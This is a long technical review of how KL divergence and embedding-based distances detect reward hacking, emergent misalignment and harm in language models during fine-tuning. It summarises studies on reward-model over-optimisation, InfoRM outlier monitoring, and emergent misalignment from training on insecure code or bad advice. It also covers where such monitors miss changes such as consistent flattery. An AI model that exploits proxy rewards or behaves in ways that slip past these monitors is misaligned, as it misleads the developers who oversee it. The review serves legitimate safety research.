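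Suppose the model under test wrote a share c of the reference, making the reference (1 − c)P + cQ. Its W₁ distance and its MMD from Q are exactly 1 − c times the true ones. With c = 0.24, both shrink by 24%, and MMD² shrinks by 42%. KL is distorted more, because the reference now gives every text at least c times the probability that the model gives it. KL from the model to the reference therefore can't exceed ln(1/c), here 1.43 nats, even when people never write what the model writes and the true value is infinite. Real contamination comes mostly from other models, and an AI-edited page is still partly human, so the actual effect is probably smaller.

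Removing suspicious texts creates the opposite error. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI answers, 64% relied on an AI-like style to spot them, and 57% excluded the answers they suspected. Filtering by style also removes people who happen to write like a model, which makes human text look further from model text than it is.

Nieth and colleagues avoided both problems by using only texts from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This is the safest choice for measuring style, but old texts become a poor guide for advice as facts change. A correct answer about a new medicine, for example, will be unlike anything in them. When researchers need current answers, they can have people write under supervision without access to a model, though this costs much more per text.

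### Matching prompts, length and format

The people and the model should be given the same task. If people answered questions about cooking and the model answered questions about medicine, the distance would mostly measure the difference in topic. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) went further and had a model rewrite 500 news articles by 50 journalists, which produced 496 usable pairs with nearly the same content. This design works well for studying style but poorly for studying safety, because the model receives the facts and advice from the human author and has little chance to make its own mistakes.

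People also change a text when they revise it, so researchers need to compare a model's revisions with human ones. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using essays about self-driving cars that 86 students wrote in 2021 and revised after receiving an expert's comments. Three language models revised the same drafts with the same comments. The students' revisions moved the essays' embeddings a short way in varied directions. The models' revisions moved them much further and in a common direction, even when the models were told to make only minimal edits. Part of this shift may reflect style, since embeddings don't separate style from meaning cleanly, but some of the models' edits clearly reversed or softened a student's conclusion.

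Length is the most common mismatch. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that human reviews of scientific papers averaged 155 words, while the averages for 12 models ranged from 194 to 516. It also found that the models used a less varied vocabulary, measured by the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio falls as any text gets longer, because common words repeat, so the longer reviews would have scored lower even if people had written them. But length can't explain the whole difference, because Llama 3.3 70B wrote the shortest reviews of the 12 models and still had the lowest ratio, 0.57 against 0.73 for people.

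Cutting both sides to the same length removes this effect. Nieth and colleagues ended every text at the first sentence break after 400 tokens. In safety comparisons, a cut can remove the warning at the end of a reply, so it is better to compare whole replies of similar length and report the difference in length separately. Matching by length would otherwise hide the shorter replies of a model that has stopped explaining its advice.

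Small differences in format can also dominate a distance. The compilers of the conversation transcripts in Nieth and colleagues' study had removed people's names, so the researchers filled the gaps with invented ones. The gaps would otherwise have marked a text as human. Gao and colleagues checked that their trusted copy and the commercial services wrapped each prompt in the same hidden formatting. Llama 3.1's default formatting inserted the current date, but the services did not, so Gao and colleagues replaced the default.

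Rewording the prompt may matter less than these other choices. Nieth and colleagues tried four more versions of their conversation prompt, which changed the models' distances but not their ranking. They kept the models and sampling settings fixed, which may be why their results were much steadier than Cummins's.

### Harm too rare for the sample

A matched reference and a sound baseline still don't help if the dangerous reply never appears in the sample. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is catastrophic. The probability that 5,000 independent replies contain no such case is

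(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61.

If a certain kind of reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring, a researcher needs about 30,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This is the smallest n, approximately, for which (1 − 1/10,000)^n is at most 0.05.

| True rate | Chance that 5,000 replies contain no case | Replies needed for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | practically zero | 299 |
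| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.5% | about 3 million |

If none of 5,000 replies is catastrophic, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,670. At that rate, a service that sends a billion replies would send about 600,000 catastrophic ones.

Showing that a model gives catastrophic answers more often than people do takes far more data than finding one such answer. If people give one in 20,000 replies and the model gives one in 10,000, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level requires about 470,000 replies from each side. It is feasible to collect that many from a model but rarely from people. The calculation also assumes perfect labels, and a classifier's false alarms would easily outnumber cases this rare.

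Repeated replies to the same prompts can miss failures that only a few prompts trigger. Suppose a model fails every time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others. One reply to each of 5,000 different prompts has a 0.7% chance of missing the failure, while ten replies to each of 500 prompts have a 61% chance. Gao and colleagues' design, with many replies to a few prompts, works because quantization and watermarks slightly change almost every reply.

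Even when a catastrophic reply appears in the sample, an average distance barely changes. With embeddings of length 1, replacing one harmless reply in 5,000 with a catastrophic one changes W₁ by at most 0.0004. With a Gaussian kernel and 600 texts, replacing one text changes MMD by at most √2/600, or about 0.002. In Nieth and colleagues' study, two human samples of that size could be up to √0.0025, or 0.05, apart by chance alone. The effect of a single reply is therefore too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between people, however well the embedding separates that reply from the others.

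Researchers worried about rare harm therefore have to look at individual replies. They can sample mostly from prompts where harm is more likely, screen the replies with a sensitive classifier, and have people read the ones it flags. The rate of harm on those prompts is not the rate in ordinary use, which also depends on how often users send such prompts. But one confirmed case shows that the model can produce the harm, and researchers can then vary the prompt to find out how easily it happens again.

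## Does distance in meaning track reward hacking better than KL?

During reward training, a policy can produce millions of replies, and people can judge only a few of them. Developers therefore want an easy-to-compute measure that rises when the policy starts to exploit its reward model. They usually use KL divergence from the reference model. Two newer methods use distances between embeddings instead, one comparing single tokens and the other whole replies.

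### How true reward changes with KL

Measuring reward hacking requires knowing the true reward, and human labels are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons between replies, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on most of these comparisons, and then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models.

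They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n replies and the one that the small reward model scores highest is kept. This doesn't change the language model. Its KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 replies gives a KL of 5.9 nats. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher.

With d = √KL(Q || Q₀), the true reward R followed a different curve for each method:

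best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. On both curves the true reward rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If the curves hold that far, the true reward returns to its starting value at 4 times the peak's KL for best-of-n and at e² (about 7.4) times the peak's KL for reinforcement learning.

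Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to a KL of about 6 nats and confirmed it at 10 nats, which takes 60,000 replies per prompt. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached the peak at almost the same KL. KL therefore predicts over-optimisation well when the training method and reward model are fixed.

KL tracks reward hacking much less well across optimization methods than within one. Reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL than best-of-n before it gained the same true reward, and also before that reward began to fall. A developer who found the peak with best-of-n and applied the same KL limit to reinforcement learning would therefore stop too early. Gao and colleagues explain that some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting the proxy or the true reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little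 KL. In the medicine example, a harmless rewording had a large KL and extra dangerous advice had a small one.

The two methods' results matched more closely when plotted against the small reward model's score than against KL, although reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak. Training already produces that score, so to be useful, a semantic distance has to track reward hacking better than both the score and KL.

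Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these algorithms, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the true reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for reply length changed the trade-off between KL and quality but did not stop the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

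Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the right amount of KL depends on the data behind the reward model. They assume that the true rewards of possible replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They then prove that the average gain over the reference model is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL limit, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K is the limit for light-tailed quantities described earlier. The part with M reflects how little the data can reveal about which replies are best. Once K exceeds it, more KL cannot buy more true reward and may lead the policy to exploit errors. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about ln 10, or 2.3, extra nats.

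To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward grew with √(ln M), which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest reward model, plain ln M fitted about as well. These tests concern how high the true reward gets, so they don't directly confirm the rule for setting the KL limit.

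A KL limit of 10 nats could therefore be sensible with one reward model and far too loose with another. A separate model produced the "true" reward in these studies, so a fall in it might mean a dangerous reply or a rambling one.

There is good reason to hope that distances in meaning would track reward hacking better than KL. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall after the peak to replies unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it may keep rewarding length well after extra length has stopped helping. KL rises with any change of wording, including changes that the reward model scores accurately. A suitable embedding could show more directly whether the policy has begun to write kinds of replies that were absent from the reward model's training data.

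### KL in current training

KL limits remain standard when developers train on human preferences. Aouad and colleagues call a limit on divergence from a reference policy the "consensus recipe" against over-optimisation. Most developers apply the limit by subtracting a penalty from the reward. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not raise the true reward reached at a given KL. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that the finding may depend on their training settings.

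Some training on problems with checkable answers drops the KL penalty, because a correct answer is harder to fake than a high score from a reward model, and good reasoning may look quite unlike the reference model's usual text. The penalty can also lower accuracy. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on school mathematics, with another language model marking the answers. Without a KL penalty, accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. With penalty weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, it ended at 88%, 78% and 61%, the last of which is below the untrained model's accuracy.

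The KL penalty can also block harmless learning. In another test, Kaczér and colleagues swapped the meanings of +, −, × and ÷ and trained a model to simplify expressions under the new rules. Ordinary training reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three harder levels, while training with the penalty stayed at 0% or 1%. The same penalty did no harm when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, so its effect on learning depends heavily on the task.

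Developers who drop the KL penalty can still compute KL, but training no longer limits it, and a large value may only mean that the model has learned something. These developers would benefit most from a better warning sign of reward hacking.

### Wasserstein distance between next tokens

Na and colleagues keep the usual method of reward training and change only the penalty. Their method, Wasserstein Policy Regularization, works as follows:

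1. At each position in a reply, take the next-token probabilities of the policy and of the reference model.
2. Compute the Sinkhorn distance, the smoothed form of the Wasserstein distance, between these two distributions. The ground cost of swapping one token for another is the distance between the two tokens' vectors in the reference model.
3. The same calculation gives each token a price, which is roughly how fast the distance would grow if the policy moved more probability onto that token.
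4. Subtract a multiple of the price of the token that the policy actually wrote from the reward.

In one of Na and colleagues' examples, a user asks about the largest fair in Massachusetts and the policy's reply begins "The largest fairs". The word "fairs" gets a large KL penalty but a small Wasserstein penalty, because the reference model favoured other words with similar vectors.

A full table of distances between all pairs of tokens would be enormous, so Na and colleagues keep only the 512 nearest neighbours of each token and the 128 most probable tokens from each model, and pool the rest. Each training step then takes 2.5% longer than with a KL penalty. But with 5 rounds of Sinkhorn rescaling instead of 10, the method did worse than KL in about two thirds of comparisons.

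The main tests used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying in a dialogue. GPT-4 compared outputs from a model trained with the Wasserstein penalty against those from one trained with KL. A win rate of 0.5 would be a tie.

| Model | Task | Win rate over KL |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Summaries | 0.608 |
| Gemma 2B | Dialogue | 0.616 |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | Dialogue | 0.560 |
| Gemma 7B | Summaries | 0.532 |

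Each figure for Gemma 2B comes from five rounds of 50 prompts, so chance would move it by about 0.03. The advantage on Gemma 2B is therefore fairly clear. If the result for the larger Gemma model comes from as many comparisons, it can't be distinguished from a tie.

Some of the gain may come from replacing the usual KL, whether or not the replacement takes account of meaning. On MT-Bench, a general test of chat ability that GPT-4 marks out of 10, the Wasserstein version scored 4.27 and the KL version 4.00. But versions using two other divergences, which rely only on token probabilities, scored 4.25 and 4.26.

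The two penalties were also highly correlated during training on summaries (0.917), so one accounts for about 84% of the variation in the other. If both were used to detect reward hacking, they would usually flag it at the same time. The Wasserstein penalty tended to be more lenient.

Na and colleagues then checked which penalty better reflects similarity in meaning. They compared replies from the policy and the reference model using BERTScore, which matches the tokens of two texts by their vectors, and correlated the scores with the negative of each penalty.

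| Task | Correlation with KL penalty | Correlation with Wasserstein penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.173 | 0.216 |
| Dialogue | 0.017 | 0.175 |

The Wasserstein penalty does better on both tasks, but even a correlation of 0.216 accounts for less than 5% of the variation in similarity. BERTScore is also a weak standard for this purpose, as He and colleagues showed by attacking it.

Comparing tokens one at a time creates a further problem for safety. Suppose the reference model answers the question about two medicines with "No" 99% of the time, and the policy always answers "Yes". If the policy then continues exactly as the reference model would have after "Yes", only that first token adds to the KL, even though the whole reply now recommends a dangerous combination.

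Here too, the KL penalty comes only from the first token, but it is ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, and it would be larger if "Yes" were less likely under the reference model. The Wasserstein penalty can't exceed the distance between the vectors for "Yes" and "No", however unlikely "Yes" was. The per-token KLs also add up to the KL between whole replies, so the guarantee about events still holds. Per-token Wasserstein distances don't add up to the Wasserstein distance between whole replies, so the earlier bound on average harm doesn't apply to this penalty.

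The win rates also don't measure safety. GPT-4 judged the summaries on relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency, and the dialogue on helpfulness, so a clear and complete answer to a dangerous request could win the comparison. Na and colleagues showed that their penalty can produce better replies, at least in small models. But they did not plot true reward against Wasserstein distance, the way Gao and colleagues plotted it against KL, so we don't know whether the point where true reward peaks is easier to predict with Wasserstein distance than with KL.

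### Learning the embedding from human preferences

The other approach builds an embedding specifically for detecting reward hacking. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extended a method called InfoRM that they had introduced a year earlier. InfoRM is a reward model that first squeezes each reply into a vector and then computes the reward from that vector alone. Its training maximises

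I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y),

where X is the text, S is the vector and Y records which of two replies people preferred. I stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. The first term rewards vectors that predict human preferences. The second penalises anything else the vector retains about the text. Researchers call this design an information bottleneck.

These quantities are hard to compute, so training uses an approximation. The network outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate of the vector, and training penalises the KL divergence between the resulting normal distribution and a standard one. This discourages the network from keeping details that don't help predict which reply people prefer. The penalty is partly meant to remove the common bias towards long answers, and policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter replies than those trained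 with an ordinary reward model.

To measure how unusual a reply is, Miao and colleagues collect vectors for replies from the reference model and compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The Mahalanobis distance of a new reply with vector s is

D(s) = √[ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) ].

Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to differences in directions where the reference replies vary little. Suppose the reference replies have a standard deviation of 1 along one coordinate and 0.1 along a second, uncorrelated coordinate. A reply that is 0.5 from the mean along the first coordinate has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5, while a reply that is 0.5 from the mean along the second has a Mahalanobis distance of 5. The Euclidean distance is 0.5 in both cases.

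Miao and colleagues use the distance D as a penalty, subtracting a multiple of it from the reward in place of KL. They also use it as an alarm, which measures the share of new replies that are outliers, meaning those with a p-value below 0.01. The p-values assume that the reference vectors follow a normal distribution with k coordinates, so that D² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. With two coordinates, a reply is an outlier if its distance is above 3.03, so the reply at distance 5 would count as one and the reply at 0.5 would not.

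About 1% of the reference model's own replies should fall beyond this threshold. The actual share is probably higher, because Miao and colleagues discard extreme reference replies before estimating the covariance, which understates how much the replies vary. The trend during training is therefore more informative than the exact share.

### How well InfoRM's distance worked

Miao and colleagues tested four models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on fifteen datasets, using GPT-4 to label which replies showed reward hacking. In InfoRM's space, these replies lay far from the reference model's replies, while the policy's other replies stayed close. When the policy trained on an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first, then rose sharply as the policy's win rate against the reference model fell. Stopping training when the share of outliers rises sharply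 could therefore prevent further decline.

The choice of distance mattered. In a comparison on Llama 2, Euclidean distances in the same space overlapped heavily between hacked and normal replies, and cosine distances were close to zero for nearly all replies.

Mahalanobis distance also worked better than KL as a penalty. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each policy when both were trained on InfoRM's reward. The remaining comparisons were ties.

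| Model | Helpfulness prompts: Mahalanobis / KL | Harmlessness prompts: Mahalanobis / KL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.0% / 13.0% | 30.0% / 24.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.7% / 15.9% | 33.3% / 27.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.2% / 17.0% | 31.6% / 27.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.4% / 16.8% | 32.0% / 26.0% |

The Mahalanobis version leads by 34 to 46 percentage points on prompts about being helpful, but by only 4 to 6 points on prompts meant to test harmlessness. Miao and colleagues attribute the large gains to the policy's freedom to change its wording under the new penalty. That freedom would matter most for helpful answers, which vary widely, and less where the main question is whether to refuse.

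The KL penalty did well on the harmlessness prompts in another comparison. With Qwen 2.5, a policy trained on an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty beat one trained on InfoRM without a penalty, 37.8% to 29.7%. With Llama 3, it was slightly ahead, 27.3% to 25.1%. Filtering the reward model's information did not remove the need for some limit on the policy.

### Reward hacking is not the same as harm

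These results are the best evidence that a distance between embeddings can detect reward hacking. Their relevance to safety depends on what GPT-4 counted as hacking. Its instructions listed excessive caution, answers that miss the point, and wordy or repetitive text. An over-cautious reply wastes the user's time but is rarely dangerous. A fluent, concise and false claim that two medicines are safe together fits none of these descriptions. A detector that caught every listed fault could therefore miss an increase in dangerous advice.

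GPT-4 also judged the win rates, so the two kinds of evidence are less independent than they look. If GPT-4 dislikes a style that people don't mind, a drop in that style would both lower the measured hacking and raise the win rate.

The reference model was fine-tuned on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. A small distance from its replies therefore means that the policy still writes like a model trained to imitate a chatbot. The tests do not show how far either model's writing was from human writing.

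The embedding also depends on the preferences used to train the reward model. If the people who compared the replies believed confident falsehoods, the bottleneck would discard the difference between a true answer and a convincing false one. InfoRM also computes the reward from the same vector as the distance, so a policy can raise its reward only by changing where its replies lie in that space. Outliers could therefore be a sign of strong optimisation in general, including optimisation that produces much better replies. Normal replies stayed near the reference model's, which counts against this explanation, but the tests involved modest improvements in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

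Counting outliers also misses changes in how often the policy gives an ordinary kind of reply. Suppose the reference model flatters users in 10% of its replies, all well inside its normal range, and the policy learns to flatter them every time. No reply is an outlier, so the count doesn't detect the change, although KL would be ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A Wasserstein distance or MMD between the two sets of vectors could detect it, because both compare how common different kinds of reply are.

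Developers can't simply add the alarm to an existing reward model. Miao and colleagues found that hacked replies were not reliably outliers among an ordinary reward model's internal vectors, and they conclude that the pattern is specific to InfoRM's space. The ability to predict human preferences was evidently not enough to make distances between a model's vectors meaningful.

### Models made broadly misaligned by narrow training

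A better test for safety would use models that have clearly become dangerous. In 2025, Betley and colleagues accidentally produced such models by training language models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting self-harm in response to an everyday question. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour, caused by fine-tuning, where both the prompts and the content of the responses fall outside the training topic. The increase must also reflect more than a general loss of ability.

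Training a model on bad advice about one subject can make it often give misaligned answers about others. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice. On 168 prompts about other subjects, they gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

Kaczér and colleagues come closest to comparing token probabilities with embeddings on such models. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on four sets of subtly harmful examples, covering code, law, medicine and security, and added one of several penalties. One penalty was the KL divergence from the original model on the training texts. Another was the squared distance between the two models' hidden states for every token, at every fifth layer. The models then answered 24 general questions many times, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for alignment and coherence.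 The table gives the share of answers that were misaligned but coherent, which was 0.08% for the original model.

| Training topic | No penalty | KL penalty | Penalty on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Law | 25.3% | 2.2% | 26.8% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 1.6% | 20.2% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 24.4% |

The KL penalty cut misalignment by more than 90% on every topic, while the penalty on hidden states did almost nothing. The KL penalty also worked well on a model with 32 billion parameters. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the pattern is the same on all four topics.

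KL succeeds partly by slowing learning in general, since harmful answers on the training topic also fell, by 31% to 62%. But harmful answers to general questions fell much more, so slower learning can't be the whole explanation. The protection may also be easy to undo. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little further training without the penalty brought the broad misalignment back.

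The failure of the other penalty is harder to interpret. Kaczér and colleagues tried five strengths, from 0.01 to 1.0, and the results hardly changed. Even the strongest barely affected how well the model learned the harmful task or the arithmetic with swapped signs, so the penalty may have been too weak to constrain the model, and a much stronger version might have worked. The penalty also compared the two models' hidden states on identical training texts, whereas the distances in earlier sections compare what the models write. The result is a reason not to assume that any distance between internal vectors protects better than KL, but it doesn't show that KL is the better measure of harm.

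*DataShield* (2026) connects KL with safety more directly. It fine-tuned models on harmless-looking examples, some of which damage safety training more than others, and then measured each model's KL from the original on harmful requests. Models trained on the low-risk examples stayed very close to the original. This agrees with the bound on events, though a large KL on such requests could still come from harmless rewording.

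*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* used a more targeted measure based on token probabilities. For pairs of misaligned and aligned replies to the same prompt, it measured how much fine-tuning raised the log probability of the misaligned reply relative to the aligned one. On ten held-out pairs, the average shift was 0.290 for the medical model, 0.296 for the financial model and 0.290 for the sports model, and nine of the ten pairs moved in the harmful direction for each model. This measure ignores harmless rewording because a person or a model has already chosen which difference matters. The three scores are too few and too similar to show whether a larger shift goes with more harm, and all the misaligned replies came from the medical model.

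Studies of models' weights suggest why the total amount of change is a poor guide. *SafeMERGE* (2025) repairs a fine-tuned model by merging some of its layers with those of a safer one. Choosing the layers by how far their weights had moved reduced harmful replies but severely damaged the model's mathematical ability, because useful learning also moves the weights. Choosing them by the direction of the change gave a better balance between safety and ability. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning did more damage when its changes overlapped with the parts of the weights that safety training most depends on. Mahalanobis distance improved on Euclidean distance in InfoRM's space for a related reason, since it counts movement in some directions more than in others. A general-purpose embedding distance measures a change of topic and a change from safe to dangerous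 advice on the same scale, so it might track harm no better than KL does.

### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how well KL and a semantic distance predict the rate of harmful behaviour in the same set of models. The claim that semantic distances are better for safety therefore rests on indirect evidence: GPT-4's preferences between replies, GPT-4's labels for reward hacking, and arguments about what KL does not measure.

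Such a study would need both models that became harmful and models that changed a lot without becoming harmful. Kaczér and colleagues' experiments already include both, since learning Faroese or new arithmetic signs changes a model a great deal. Researchers could save copies throughout training, collect each copy's replies to the same new prompts, and compute KL and semantic distance from those replies. They could then test whether, among copies with about the same KL, those with the larger semantic distance give more dangerous replies.

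The harm should be broken down by type. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that two models with the same overall rate can be misaligned in entirely different ways, and it compares eight behaviours separately. An embedding might easily detect hostile language but miss bad medical advice, and an average over all types would hide that difference.

Reply length needs particular care because it affects KL, which adds up over tokens, and many embeddings. It could therefore create a correlation between distance and harm, or hide a real one. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in length between the two sets of training examples. With lengths matched, the models could again go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues have published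 their code, so other researchers could retrain the models and add the missing measurements.

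## Measuring distance by the situations a policy brings about

The distances so far compare what models write. Many models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands or using other tools. The harm an agent does depends on what its text changes in the world. The commands "rm -r ./data" and "rm -r /data" differ by one character, but the first deletes a folder inside the current project and the second deletes a folder that the whole computer may rely on. Swapping one for the other in a task of a thousand commands barely changes the transcript. A small change can also do harm when it is repeated. An automated pump that gives a diabetic patient slightly too little insulin every few minutes never takes an unusual action, but the patient's blood sugar can rise far above the healthy range.

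### Counting situations

The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of time it spends in each situation s taking each action a:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · average of Σ γ^t · [1 if the policy is in s and takes a at step t, otherwise 0],

where the sum runs over all steps t, and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. For tasks of a fixed length, researchers can drop the discount and count steps. If harm depends only on the situation and the action, the average harm per step is Σ ρ(s, a) · harm(s, a). Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore do the same harm on average.

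Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps of reading files, and one command permanently deletes the user's data. People run this command by mistake once in 100,000 steps. A careless agent runs it once in 500 steps but otherwise acts exactly as people do, both before and after the data is gone. A harmless agent deletes data as rarely as people do, but where two commands for reading files have the same effect, it uses the second 90% of the time, while people use the first 90% of the time.

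| | People | Careless agent | Harmless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that end with the data gone | 1% | 86% | 1% |
| Share of steps with the data gone | 0.5% | 57% | 0.5% |
| KL of actions from people's, average per step | 0 | 0.004 nats | 1.76 nats |
| KL of actions from people's, whole task | 0 | 3.7 nats | 1,758 nats |
| KL of situations from people's | 0 | 2.3 nats | 0 |

The last row distinguishes only two situations, data present and data gone. It separates the agents correctly, while both rows about actions rank the harmless agent as the larger departure. The whole-task KL is above zero for the careless agent, and it can never be smaller than the KL between situations, because grouping cannot raise KL. But 3.7 nats would be hard to notice among the harmless habits that add up over a long task. If the last row also counted actions, as the full occupancy measure does, the harmless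 agent's habit would again look like a large departure.

A distance based on how much time a policy spends in each situation can give too little weight to brief disasters. An agent that emails a password to a stranger once in every 1,000-step task spends 0.1% of its steps doing so. The description of a situation should therefore include lasting facts, such as whether a secret has leaked, so that every step after the leak also counts toward the distance.

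### A guarantee about true reward

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy reward as one that correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions of a reference policy. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward multiplied by −1.

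In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as everyone drives normally. But autonomous cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramp to a highway. Traffic already on the highway flowed freely, while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely.

The main theorem measures each gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy:

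true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where χ² = Σ ρ_Q(s, a)²/ρ₀(s, a) − 1 is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the policy, ρ_Q, and of the reference, ρ₀. It is closely related to the Rényi divergence of order 2, which equals ln(1 + χ²), so it punishes rare situations that become common much more than KL does. For the situations in the example above, the careless agent's χ² from people is 64.

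The proof rescales the proxy and the true reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The difference has variance 1 − r². A new policy changes how often each situation occurs, which can raise the average of this difference by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). If the average proxy reward rises by more than that, the average true reward must rise too.

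With r = 0.8, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation at χ² = 1.25 raises the true reward by at least 0.41 standard deviations. At χ² = 4, the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.25 standard deviations for the same proxy gain. A developer has to know r to use the bound, which takes some information about the true reward. The policy must also stay within situations that the reference policy sometimes reaches. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that a correlation doesn't constrain the true reward anywhere else, so it could be arbitrarily bad there. The paper also derives the exact worst case among true rewards with a given correlation, which is a gain of 0.50 in the first example and a loss of 0.24 in the second. Policies trained against this worst case had better worst-case rewards than those trained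 with Laidlaw and colleagues' method in all the environments tested.

Penalties on the average difference in action probabilities can't give such a guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this with an example of four situations, two of which matter. At each step, the reference policy has a small chance of leaving a good situation for a permanently bad one that the proxy scores higher, and a second policy doubles that chance. If the chance is small and the episode correspondingly long, the penalty per step is close to zero, but the share of time spent in the good situation falls from half to about one third. The proof depends on averaging over steps, since a KL summed over the whole episode would not shrink to zero.

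### Penalties on actions and on occupancy

To train with an occupancy penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues had to estimate ρ_Q/ρ₀, which nobody can compute exactly for a complicated policy. They trained a classifier to guess which of the two policies had produced a given situation and action. The best possible classifier's log odds equal log(ρ_Q/ρ₀). They alternated between updating the classifier and updating the policy.

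The experiments used a chatbot and four simulated environments. One was the traffic simulator and another was the insulin problem, where the proxy prioritized low treatment costs. In a pandemic simulation, the policy set lockdown rules, and the proxy left out the political damage they caused. In a small grid world, a robot watered tomatoes but could make them all look watered by standing in a sprinkler. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) for the best version of each type of penalty.

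| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Action penalties prevented the collapse in every task, but in the pandemic and insulin tasks they did no better than the reference policy. The occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the insulin task and 21% in the pandemic task.

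The comparison slightly favours occupancy penalties, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried four versions of them and only two of action penalties. This doesn't matter in three environments, where every occupancy version beat both action versions. But in traffic, penalising situations without actions did worse than penalising actions. All the figures are medians over five runs at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A developer could not observe that reward and would have to guess the strength, but a rough guess would be less risky with occupancy penalties because they tended to work over a wider range of strengths.

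### When the episode is a single reply

When a chatbot answers one question, the prompt is the only situation and the whole reply is the only action, so a divergence between occupancy measures is the same as the average divergence between reply distributions. Treating each token as an action changes nothing for KL, because the situation is then the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it.

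Laidlaw and colleagues compared two divergences, χ² and KL, as penalties in a chatbot test where a large reward model supplied the "true" reward. That reward reached 16.94 with the χ² penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the reference model and 9.16 with no penalty. The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with KL.

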